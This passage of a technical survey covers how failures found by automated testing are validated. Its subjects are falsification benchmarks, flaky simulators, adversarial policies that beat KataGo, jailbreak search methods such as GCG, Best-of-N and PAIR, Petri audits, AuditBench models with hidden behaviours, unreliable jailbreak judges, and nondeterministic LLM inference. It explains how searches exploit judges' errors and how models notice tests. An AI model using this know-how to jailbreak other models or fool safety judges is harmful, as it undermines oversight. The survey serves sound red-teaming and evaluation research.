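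| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Gearbox: engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| Five cars: a nested rule about gaps | 10 (37) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
| Pacemaker: 8 to 15 paced beats in 10 s | 6 (576) | not reported | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |
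| Steam condenser: pressure stays within limits | 0 | not reported | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tools had different simulation budgets. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, stopped after 100 simulations, while Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, divided its 1,500 among all the requirements of a model. Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner. Many of the benchmarks are also easy, since random testing succeeded in all ten trials on 15 of the 29 requirements with this type of input.

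GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the signal names and the robustness of earlier attempts. If the aim is to make a car exceed a speed and the inputs are named "throttle" and "brake", anyone who knows about cars would hold the throttle down, which random testing rarely does for long enough. These public benchmarks may also have been in GPT-5's training data. On the nested rule about gaps, where general knowledge helps less, GLLMPro did worse than random testing.

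Participants submit the starting conditions and the input signal from each trial. Khandait then uses a separate validator to check that the input lies within the permitted range, that it makes the model violate the requirement, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. The organisers introduced this step in 2021, and according to the *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (2021) it uncovered several issues that year.

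The validator still rejects some of the violations that tools report. FalCAuN, which reduces signals to separate points, reported some violations that the validator rejected because the tool had ignored the signal between those points. The validator also rejected inputs from ARIsTEO for a fuel controller whose throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees. The original inputs stayed below that limit, but the results file stored too few digits and rounded the angle up to exactly 61.2. Part-X reported violations of two fuel-controller requirements in all 20 trials, and the validator confirmed none. An unconfirmed violation was not necessarily rejected, because the validator does not yet support every model.

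Part-X also estimates what share of inputs violates a requirement, which would be useful when a search finds no violations. For the steam condenser, its upper bound was 0.0027 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But the bounds are hard to trust. For one requirement on second gear, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found violations in all ten trials. Random testing needed 74 simulations on average to violate the same requirement, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of inputs violate it.

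### Simulators that disagree with themselves and each other

Rerunning a test can validate a failure only if the simulator gives the same result each time. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, list several reasons why it may not, including rounding, the order in which parallel threads run, and delays in messages between components. Small differences accumulate until one run ends in a collision and the next does not. Programmers call a test flaky when its results vary in this way.

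Estimates of how many simulation tests are flaky differ widely. According to Valle and colleagues' summary, Amini and colleagues reran generated tests in several autonomous-driving set-ups and found "soft" flakiness, which roughly means that measured values vary, in 4 to 68 per cent of tests. "Hard" flakiness, where the verdict itself changes, reached 74 per cent in some set-ups. A study by Osikowicz and colleagues, cited in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), found that a third of the scenarios run in the CARLA driving simulator were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1 to 5 per cent, depending on what counts as a failing test.

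These are percentages of tests, not failures, so they do not give the share of failures that would disappear on a rerun. A flaky test may fail in nine runs out of ten or in one out of a hundred, and finding out which requires repeated runs.

The cause of the variation also matters. Valle and colleagues studied a lift-dispatching system from the manufacturer Orona and a small wheeled robot. The lift simulator is deterministic, but the dispatching algorithm makes random choices, so a failure that occurs in some runs is part of the product's real behaviour. The robot's results vary mainly because of the simulator and the software around it, so its failures may be artefacts.

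They found that shortening a failing input often makes the failure more reliable to reproduce. Their method, based on delta debugging, removes parts of the input, reruns what is left several times, and keeps the shorter version if the same kind of failure still occurs. A day of lift traffic with thousands of passengers may shrink to the few calls that trigger the failure. With the other calls removed, the run has fewer chances to take a different course.

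A witness file can omit part of the scenario without anyone noticing. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that, by default, CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene. A file that lists only the requested traffic may therefore not be enough to rebuild the traffic that caused the crash.

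Two simulators can give different results for the same test even if each is consistent. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a framework called digital siblings, which generates tests on two simulators separately and combines the results, on the premise that a failure that appears in both is less likely to be flaky. Agreement is a sensible way to decide which failures to examine first, but the others are still worth keeping because one simulator may model a real hazard that the other leaves out.

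### The attacks on KataGo

Game-playing programs avoid most of these problems, because the simulator is the game itself and its rules are exact. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human.

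Tony Wang and colleagues wanted an attacker that beat KataGo but otherwise played badly, because a loss to a stronger player would not by itself reveal a fault. Wang, a novice, later beat their strongest attacker twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points.

The attacker started as a neural network with random weights and learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which required querying that network but not seeing its weights. An untrained player never beats KataGo, so training began against an early, weak version. Whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, it faced a later version or one that searched more positions before each move (measured in "visits").

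The first successful attack took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer-Go rules that KataGo was trained and set to use. Human players would normally agree that the attacker's scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would then have won, so the attack is a doubtful witness under that way of scoring, although it is valid under the computer-Go rules.

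Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the search against the defended version, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and found a different weakness. The new attacker lets KataGo build a closed ring of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

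| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search, defended version | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, defended version | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, original version | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, original version | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, original version | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

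The researchers published their code and many complete game records. Anyone can replay a record, check that each move was legal, and count the score. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, includes positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits. A record proves that one game took place as described, but KataGo may play differently in a new game, so readers also need the win rates.

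People could also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and then played without computer help. According to the site's *Human games* page, he beat JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on the KGS server, in 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, and he beat Leela Zero, another Go program, in six of nine games. Others have since reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo and several other programs.

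The trained attacker itself transferred much less well. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. Someone who tested only the attacker might have concluded that these programs were nearly immune. Pelrine could adapt the strategy to his opponent, while the attacker still predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search won 94.1 per cent of games against the original attacker, according to the project's page *Adversarial policies in Go*. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it started winning again with a variant of the same attack.

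Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was the cause. New attacks beat all of them:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
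|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
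| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, the separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. Still, a saved collection of old failures is a weak test of a repair, because each defended version of KataGo handled the attacks it had trained on but lost to variants that a human could answer just as easily.

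Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In their nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, which would require finding new attacks with much less computing power.

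## Searching a language model's inputs and judging its answers

A chatbot accepts almost any text, and no rule determines whether its answer is unsafe, whereas the rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won.

An attack on an image classifier can change a pixel by 1/255 of its range and measure how the score changes. Text has no steps that small, and replacing one token in a prompt may reverse the prompt's meaning or make no difference. A search can still compute a gradient, because the model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, but following the gradient usually leads to numbers that match no token. The search can use the gradient as a rough guide to which replacements to try, but it then has to run the model on each one.

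The answers are also hard to check. The simplest checker looks for a refusal phrase at the start of the answer and counts every answer without one as unsafe. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent, and the model instead warns parents to keep detergent away from children. The warning contains no refusal phrase, so this checker counts it as unsafe.

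Most researchers therefore use a judge, which is either a classifier trained for the task or a general chat model given grading instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to fulfil a forbidden request, and the attack success rate is the share of requests for which an attack works. In practice, this is usually measured as the share for which the judge labels the attack successful.

### Three search loops

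| Loop | What it needs | What it scores | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level optimisation | The model's weights, to compute gradients | How likely the model is to begin by agreeing, or a judge's verdict | A request with extra tokens that often make no sense to a reader |
| Repeated sampling | Permission to send many prompts and read the answers | A judge's score for each answer | The highest-scoring answer and its prompt |
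| A second model that revises prompts | Another language model, and the target's answers | Usually a judge's score | A readable prompt or conversation |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method of each kind. GCG, the token-level method, swaps tokens to make the model more likely to open its answer agreeably. A model can open agreeably and then write nothing useful, so a variant, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's verdict on the whole answer instead. Best-of-N makes small random changes to the characters of a request, collects many answers, and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In PAIR, a second language model reads the target's answer and rewrites the prompt.

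The second model can also learn to search. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, some of them from the non-profit lab Transluce, trained investigator models to approximate the distribution of prompts given a target behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

P(prompt | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | prompt) × P(prompt)

so a good proposal is both likely to cause the behaviour and likely as a piece of text. The second factor steers the search away from meaningless strings. Most of the cost falls in training, after which the investigator can propose prompts quickly.

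Transluce later used reinforcement learning to train investigators to write realistic prompts for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Someone or something must judge whether a response meets the criterion, so the bound is only as reliable as that judgement.

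### Petri and automated audits

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches through whole conversations. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0 was released at the same time.

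An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of a user at the start of a manic episode who wants help with a destructive plan. One language model, the auditor, plays the user. It also writes the target's standing instructions and invents the results of any tools the target calls. If the target declines to help, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. Rolling back removes the abandoned branch from the target's record of the conversation but not from the auditor's.

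When the conversation ends, a third model, the judge, reads all the branches and scores each of a list of traits from 1 to 10, citing numbered messages as evidence. For a witness, the citations are more useful than the scores, because a reader can check what the target wrote. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* warns that the judge is not perfectly calibrated and recommends comparing runs instead of relying on absolute scores.

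The judge also scores the audit itself on whether the auditor failed to set up the scenario, whether the conversation became repetitive, whether the setting was plausible, and whether the target noticed the test. Meridian Labs advises users to look at these scores first and to read the transcript if any is poor.

Making a test more realistic can make its results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that prompts the auditor to revise implausible messages. Together, the two changes produced a median reduction of 47.3 per cent in signs that Claude models recognised the test. But they also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets missed or ignored them. A low score can therefore mean that the target never encountered the situation the seed was meant to create.

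Anthropic ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target, and had three judges from different companies score every transcript. Petri 3.0 adds Bloom, which writes test scenarios from a description of a behaviour. It also adds Dish, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, which runs the target inside the real software of a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The tools in a standard Petri audit are simulated, so a transcript in which the target deletes a folder shows only that the target requested the deletion. Confirming a real deletion requires checking the environment.

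An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless researchers already know what faults the model has. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as a hidden loyalty, that the models do not disclose when asked. Like the neural networks with planted counterexamples, AuditBench lets researchers measure how many known faults a search misses.

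### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model never gives an unsafe answer, and a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of its answers. A researcher makes 100 attempts at one request and claims a success if the judge flags any of them. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. On a benchmark of 400 requests, the researcher would report about 254 successful attacks on a model that never failed. With 1,000 attempts per request, nearly all 400 would count as successes.

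Schwinn and colleagues allowed Best-of-N up to 10,000 attempts per request. To keep the chance of a false finding below 5 per cent over that many attempts, the judge must wrongly flag no more than about one answer in 195,000. A few hundred labelled answers are too few to confirm an error rate that low.

In practice, a judge's errors are correlated. It may misclassify one style of answer every time, flagging most answers to one request and none to another. Fewer requests then produce false findings than the formula predicts, but those false findings recur when the researcher samples again, so they look confirmed. If the search also uses the judge's score to choose its next attempt, it will favour any wording that the judge tends to misclassify.

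To test judges on the output of real searches, Schwinn and colleagues ran GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N, PAIR and plain requests against four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged some of the answers, and people labelled 6,642 of these on a five-point scale. Four other judges classified the same answers.

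On a subset of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless according to human labels, the judges were right 57 per cent of the time on average according to the paper's text, and 53 per cent according to a figure caption. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict did not help much. One judge was also scored on how well it ranked harmful answers above harmless ones, using a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, its scores ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, which optimises against a judge, to 0.64 for GCG.

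That difference fits the idea that a search can learn to exploit a judge, but other results in the paper are less clear. Neither the human ratings of harm nor the judges' scores rose consistently as the attacks progressed. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly stop the model from refusing and do not make the content more harmful. They also kept only answers that StrongREJECT flagged, which removed most early refusals and could hide an improvement in the attacks.

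Schwinn and colleagues say PAIR works without feedback from a judge, although their own description of it includes such feedback. Davis and colleagues found that PAIR needs a score at every step. Researchers who compare "judge-free" attacks should therefore check the code they ran.

### Correcting a success rate for precision

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Schwinn and colleagues correct the reported success rate by multiplying it by precision. In a hypothetical example, attack A has a reported rate of 90 per cent and a precision of 40 per cent, while attack B has a reported rate of 60 per cent and a precision of 80 per cent. The corrected rates are 36 per cent for A and 48 per cent for B, so B is the better attack. They show such a reversal on the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B, where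 Best-of-N had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected one.

The correction has limits, because if a search produces five flagged answers to a request, at least one may be real even when precision is low. With a precision of 30 per cent and independent errors, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. This helps only if some of the flags are right. For the model that never fails, precision is zero, so more flagged answers add no evidence.

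The correction also does not account for harmful answers that the judge missed. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured both kinds of error for four judges, HarmBench's own trained classifier and three small chat models. The test used 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people, who had found 270 of them (45 per cent) harmful. The last column below, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate each judge would have reported.

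| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Multiplying the classifier's 53 per cent by its precision gives 44 per cent, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction turns 8 per cent into slightly less than 8. The reason is that

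reported rate × precision = true rate × recall

because both sides equal the share of answers that are harmful and flagged. Dividing by recall recovers the true rate, but measuring recall requires people to label answers that the judge did not flag. In a search where nearly every answer is harmless, they would have to read a great many to find the few that it missed.

Precision also depends on how often the model fails. The classifier wrongly flagged 52 of the 326 harmless answers, or 16 per cent. If only 1 per cent of answers were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, 10,000 answers would include 100 harmful ones. The classifier would flag 97 of those and about 1,580 harmless answers, so its precision would fall from 0.835 to 0.06. Plain refusals are probably easier to recognise than the harmless answers in Gao's set, so the real fall may be smaller. Still, a precision figure from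 a published validation set may not apply to a new search.

### Why the studies disagree about judges

In Gao's study, the trained classifier is the best judge by a wide margin. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ranks the same classifier third of six methods, behind two that use a chat model. Schwinn and colleagues find that it performs close to chance, with 45 per cent accuracy in one condition.

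Mu compared evaluators from six projects on two sets of labelled answers. One set has 400 answers, including refusals. The other has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 of these as successful jailbreaks. Five of the evaluators rely on a chat model, and Mu used the same 27-billion-parameter model for all five.

| Evaluator | How it decides | F1, 400 answers | F1, 330 answers |
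|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | A chat model splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores each | 92.5% | 89.3% |
| StrongREJECT | A chat model checks for refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 89.8% | 85.0% |
| HarmBench | A trained classifier gives one verdict | 88.5% | not given in the text |
| JailbreakBench | A chat model gives one verdict | 81.2% | 69.6% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Accuracy would be misleading on the second set, because a judge that never reported a jailbreak would be right 78 per cent of the time. JailbreakBench's method was 85.5 per cent accurate on that set, but more than a third of the jailbreaks it reported were false.

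JADES's developers built the first set and JailMeter's developers built the second, so JADES's lead on the second set is the stronger evidence for JADES as an evaluator.

The chat models explain part of the disagreement with Gao, whose judges had 3 to 7 billion parameters and used one short, untuned prompt. Davis and colleagues ran three other small chat models on the same 596 answers and found recall between 1 and 59 per cent. Mu's model was larger, and its developers had modified it to refuse less. Judges can refuse to grade harmful text, and a program that counts a refusal as "not harmful" will report too few failures. Since version 3.0.6, Petri has recorded no score when its judge refuses, according to Meridian Labs.

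The choice of answers matters even more. Gao used the set that HarmBench's developers had assembled to validate their classifier. Schwinn and colleagues kept only answers that another judge had already flagged. Suppose a judge classifies 900 obvious refusals correctly but does no better than chance on 100 ambiguous answers. Its accuracy is 95 per cent on the whole set and 50 per cent on the ambiguous answers. A study of all answers and a study of flagged ones can therefore report very different figures for the same judge, and both can be correct. The figure for flagged answers is more relevant to a search that reports only those.

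Human labels also follow different rules. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague or unconvincing answers. Some of the judges' "errors" are therefore disagreements about the safety property.

StrongREJECT's precision on Schwinn and colleagues' data was either about 22 per cent or about 78 per cent, because their reported counts and percentages disagree. Among the answers it flagged, they report 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, which makes about 22 per cent harmful, but they give the harmful share as 78 per cent.

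### Working backwards from the answer

Davis and colleagues propose an evaluator that does not ask a chat model directly whether an answer complies. Their "semantic reconstruction game" works backwards:

1. A chat model reads only the answer and writes down the request that its content would satisfy, leaving out anything the answer merely repeats or refuses. If there is no such content, the verdict is "no jailbreak".
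2. The model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. It compares the original request with the reconstruction and one decoy at a time, in random order, and says which of them asks for the same thing, or that neither does.
4. The answer counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

The detergent warning would yield a request for safety advice, which does not match a request for an advertisement.

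This made the results depend less on which chat model was used. For one token-level attack, a direct yes/no question gave success rates of 6, 10 and 88 per cent with three chat models, while the game gave 48, 36 and 42 per cent. Each rate comes from 50 attempts. Each chat model also guided its own run of the attack, so part of the 82-point spread with the yes/no question may come from differences in the answers rather than the verdicts.

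Davis and colleagues describe the game as conservative, meaning that it misses some jailbreaks in exchange for fewer false positives. Their error counts only partly support this. The ranges below cover the three chat models.

| Evaluator | False positives, HarmBench | Jailbreaks found, of 270 | False positives, StrongREJECT | Jailbreaks found, of 291 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction game | 16–29 | 104–192 | 93–114 | 167–205 |
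| StrongREJECT's rubric | 13–22 | 34–61 | 13–69 | 51–72 |
| Direct yes/no question | 4–59 | 4–158 | 7–105 | 10–163 |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 142 | 243 | 716 | 278 |

The game makes the trade that Davis and colleagues describe when compared with phrase matching. It finds far more jailbreaks than the rubric and, on the StrongREJECT answers, produces more false positives with every chat model. On HarmBench its precision is 85 to 89 per cent, against 65 to 77 for the rubric, because it finds so many more real cases. On StrongREJECT its precision is only 63 to 68 per cent, so about a third of its findings there are wrong.

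The rubric did much better in Mu's study, which used a larger chat model and StrongREJECT's released threshold. Davis and colleagues set their own threshold of 0.5, which may have been too strict for their smaller models.

### From a flagged answer to a witness

A corrected success rate does not show which flagged answers are actually unsafe, so anyone who wants to report a particular answer as a witness has to check it.

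Checking the answers with a second judge that played no part in the search is an easy first filter. It removes errors peculiar to the first judge, but judges also share errors. When Schwinn and colleagues selected answers that three of their judges had all got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17 per cent. It would have stayed above 50 per cent if the errors had been independent. The researchers also found requests on which nearly all the judges agreed but contradicted the human labels, so a majority vote is not enough either.

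People should read every answer that a report presents as a witness. This is practical because a report usually claims a few dozen findings, even though the search may generate a million answers. Readers need the original request, the full answer and a written rule for what counts as a violation, including how to treat partial or incorrect help. Human readers can make mistakes too. Gao found that harmless text placed around a harmful answer changed the verdicts of all three chat-model judges in more than half of cases and misled a human reader in two of 80.

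Researchers who also report a success rate should label a random sample of the answers flagged in the same search and state the precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, with its uncertainty. If 80 of 100 sampled answers are harmful, the 95 per cent interval is about 71 to 87 per cent. It is better to sample each attack separately, because precision can differ enough between attacks to change their ranking.

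The witness file should include the model's full answer along with the prompt, the conversation and the judge's verdict. JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, was an early attempt to make this routine. It kept a public store of "artifacts", which were attack prompts submitted with the target models' responses. Its judging method had the lowest F1 score in Mu's first test, but anyone can regrade the stored responses with a better method.

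More recent tools and datasets are designed for such regrading. Petri's logs contain the whole audit, so a user can run a new judge on them without repeating the conversation. Schwinn and colleagues have released two datasets. JudgeStressTest, which is for testing new judges, contains 971 human-labelled answers that at most one of their four judges graded correctly. ReliableBench contains 41 requests whose answers were easier to judge, though the judges' average accuracy on them was still only 70 per cent.

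Some answers are too dangerous to publish. The finder can publish the SHA-256 hash of such an answer and show the text only to qualified reviewers, who can use the hash to check that the text is the same. The stored answer records what the model wrote once, so measuring how often the same prompt produces an unsafe answer requires further runs.

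## Replaying a failure that happens only some of the time

Suppose a prompt produced an unsafe answer yesterday, and a colleague who sends the same prompt today gets a refusal. The two possible causes are sampling and rounding. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and most chatbots then sample, which means they pick a token at random according to those probabilities. Rounding can change the probabilities themselves from one run to the next. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect of sampling "algorithmic stochasticity" and the effect of rounding and other differences in the computing system "system-level nondeterminism".

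A tester can remove the randomness of sampling in two ways. Temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens, and setting it to 0 makes the software always pick the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Saving and reusing the random seed instead repeats the same random draws. Neither method guarantees the same answer, because both depend on the computed probabilities, which can vary between runs.

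### Why the likeliest token can change

Rounding errors are usually too small to affect the choice of token, but they can change it when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while another run of the same question gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding chose a different word each time, and the answers diverged from there because each new word depends on the words before it.

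A saved seed may also fail to reproduce an answer. The software uses each random number to select a token, so a slight shift in the probabilities changes the selection only if the number falls close to the boundary between two tokens. This is rare for any one token, but the risk adds up over a long answer. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63 per cent chance of changing somewhere.

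Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 settings, one for each combination of two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They did this in each of three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps 8 significant binary digits and FP16 keeps 11. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps 24.

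The table gives the results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems. The first three numeric columns show the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points. The last two show the standard deviation of answer length for the same problem, in tokens, averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
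|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but 9.15 is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst settings was wider. The small number of problems exaggerates the effect, because one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

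The two DeepSeek models vary most because they write long chains of reasoning, which give them more chances to diverge. On MATH500, over 90 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers diverged at some point across the BF16 settings, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. These tests covered mathematics and programming, not safety. But if a model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply, the same rounding differences could determine which it does.

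FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4 per cent.

### Why other users' requests matter

Since rounding errors depend on the order of addition, that order must have changed between runs. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) disputes this. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same result, to the last bit, every time, and the usual calculations for generating text don't depend on which thread finishes first.

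The lab attributes the variation to batch size, which is how many users' requests the server processes together. In a large batch, each GPU core can add up the numbers for one request from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results, which changes the order of addition. The server would give the same answers again if it received the same requests in the same batches, but a user can't see or control what other people send.

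To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". An unsafe answer could follow from a similarly rare divergence, and how often it appeared might depend on how busy the server was.

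The remedy is a batch-invariant calculation, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the software can always split a sum of 1,000 numbers into three parts of 256 and one of 232, instead of basing the split on how many cores are free. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Deterministic inference is slower. Processing 1,000 short requests on one GPU took 26 seconds with the standard software, vLLM, compared with 55 seconds for the first deterministic version and 42 for an improved one. Batch invariance also doesn't remove differences between GPU models or software versions, so a replay must still use the same GPU model and software versions as the original run.

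LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another widely used serving program, adopted the lab's approach. In 2026 Joshi and colleagues mentioned that deterministic variants of vLLM and SGLang run noticeably slower. Hosted interfaces give users less control. Joshi and colleagues, citing OpenAI's 2024 documentation, describe a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice when the system has changed, but OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" answers. A provider can also replace the model without changing its name.

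### Exact and statistical witnesses

An exact witness is a recorded run that someone else can repeat token for token with the same weights, software and seed. Besides the details that any neural-network witness needs, its file must record the decoding settings and the number of GPUs. A tester who controls the hardware can avoid most of the variation caused by batching by running the prompt alone. If the search found the failure in a batch of prompts, the tester should check that it also occurs when the prompt runs alone, then save that run.

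A statistical witness is an input with a measured failure rate and an interval showing how uncertain that rate is. A repeat has to produce a rate consistent with the first one, but not the same words. A statistical witness is usually the best anyone can offer for a hosted model. It also gives more information about the risk in normal use, because an exact witness could record a failure that happens once in a million runs.

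Suppose a tester sends a prompt 20 more times and finds seven unsafe answers. The estimated failure rate is 7/20, or 35 per cent, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 59 per cent. If the true rate were 15 per cent, seven or more failures in 20 runs would occur about 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 59 per cent, seven or fewer would be equally unlikely. With 70 failures in 200 runs, the estimate would still be 35 per cent, but the interval would narrow to about 28 to 42 per cent.

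Rare failures are difficult to reproduce even when they are real. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the probability of at least one failure in ten retries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

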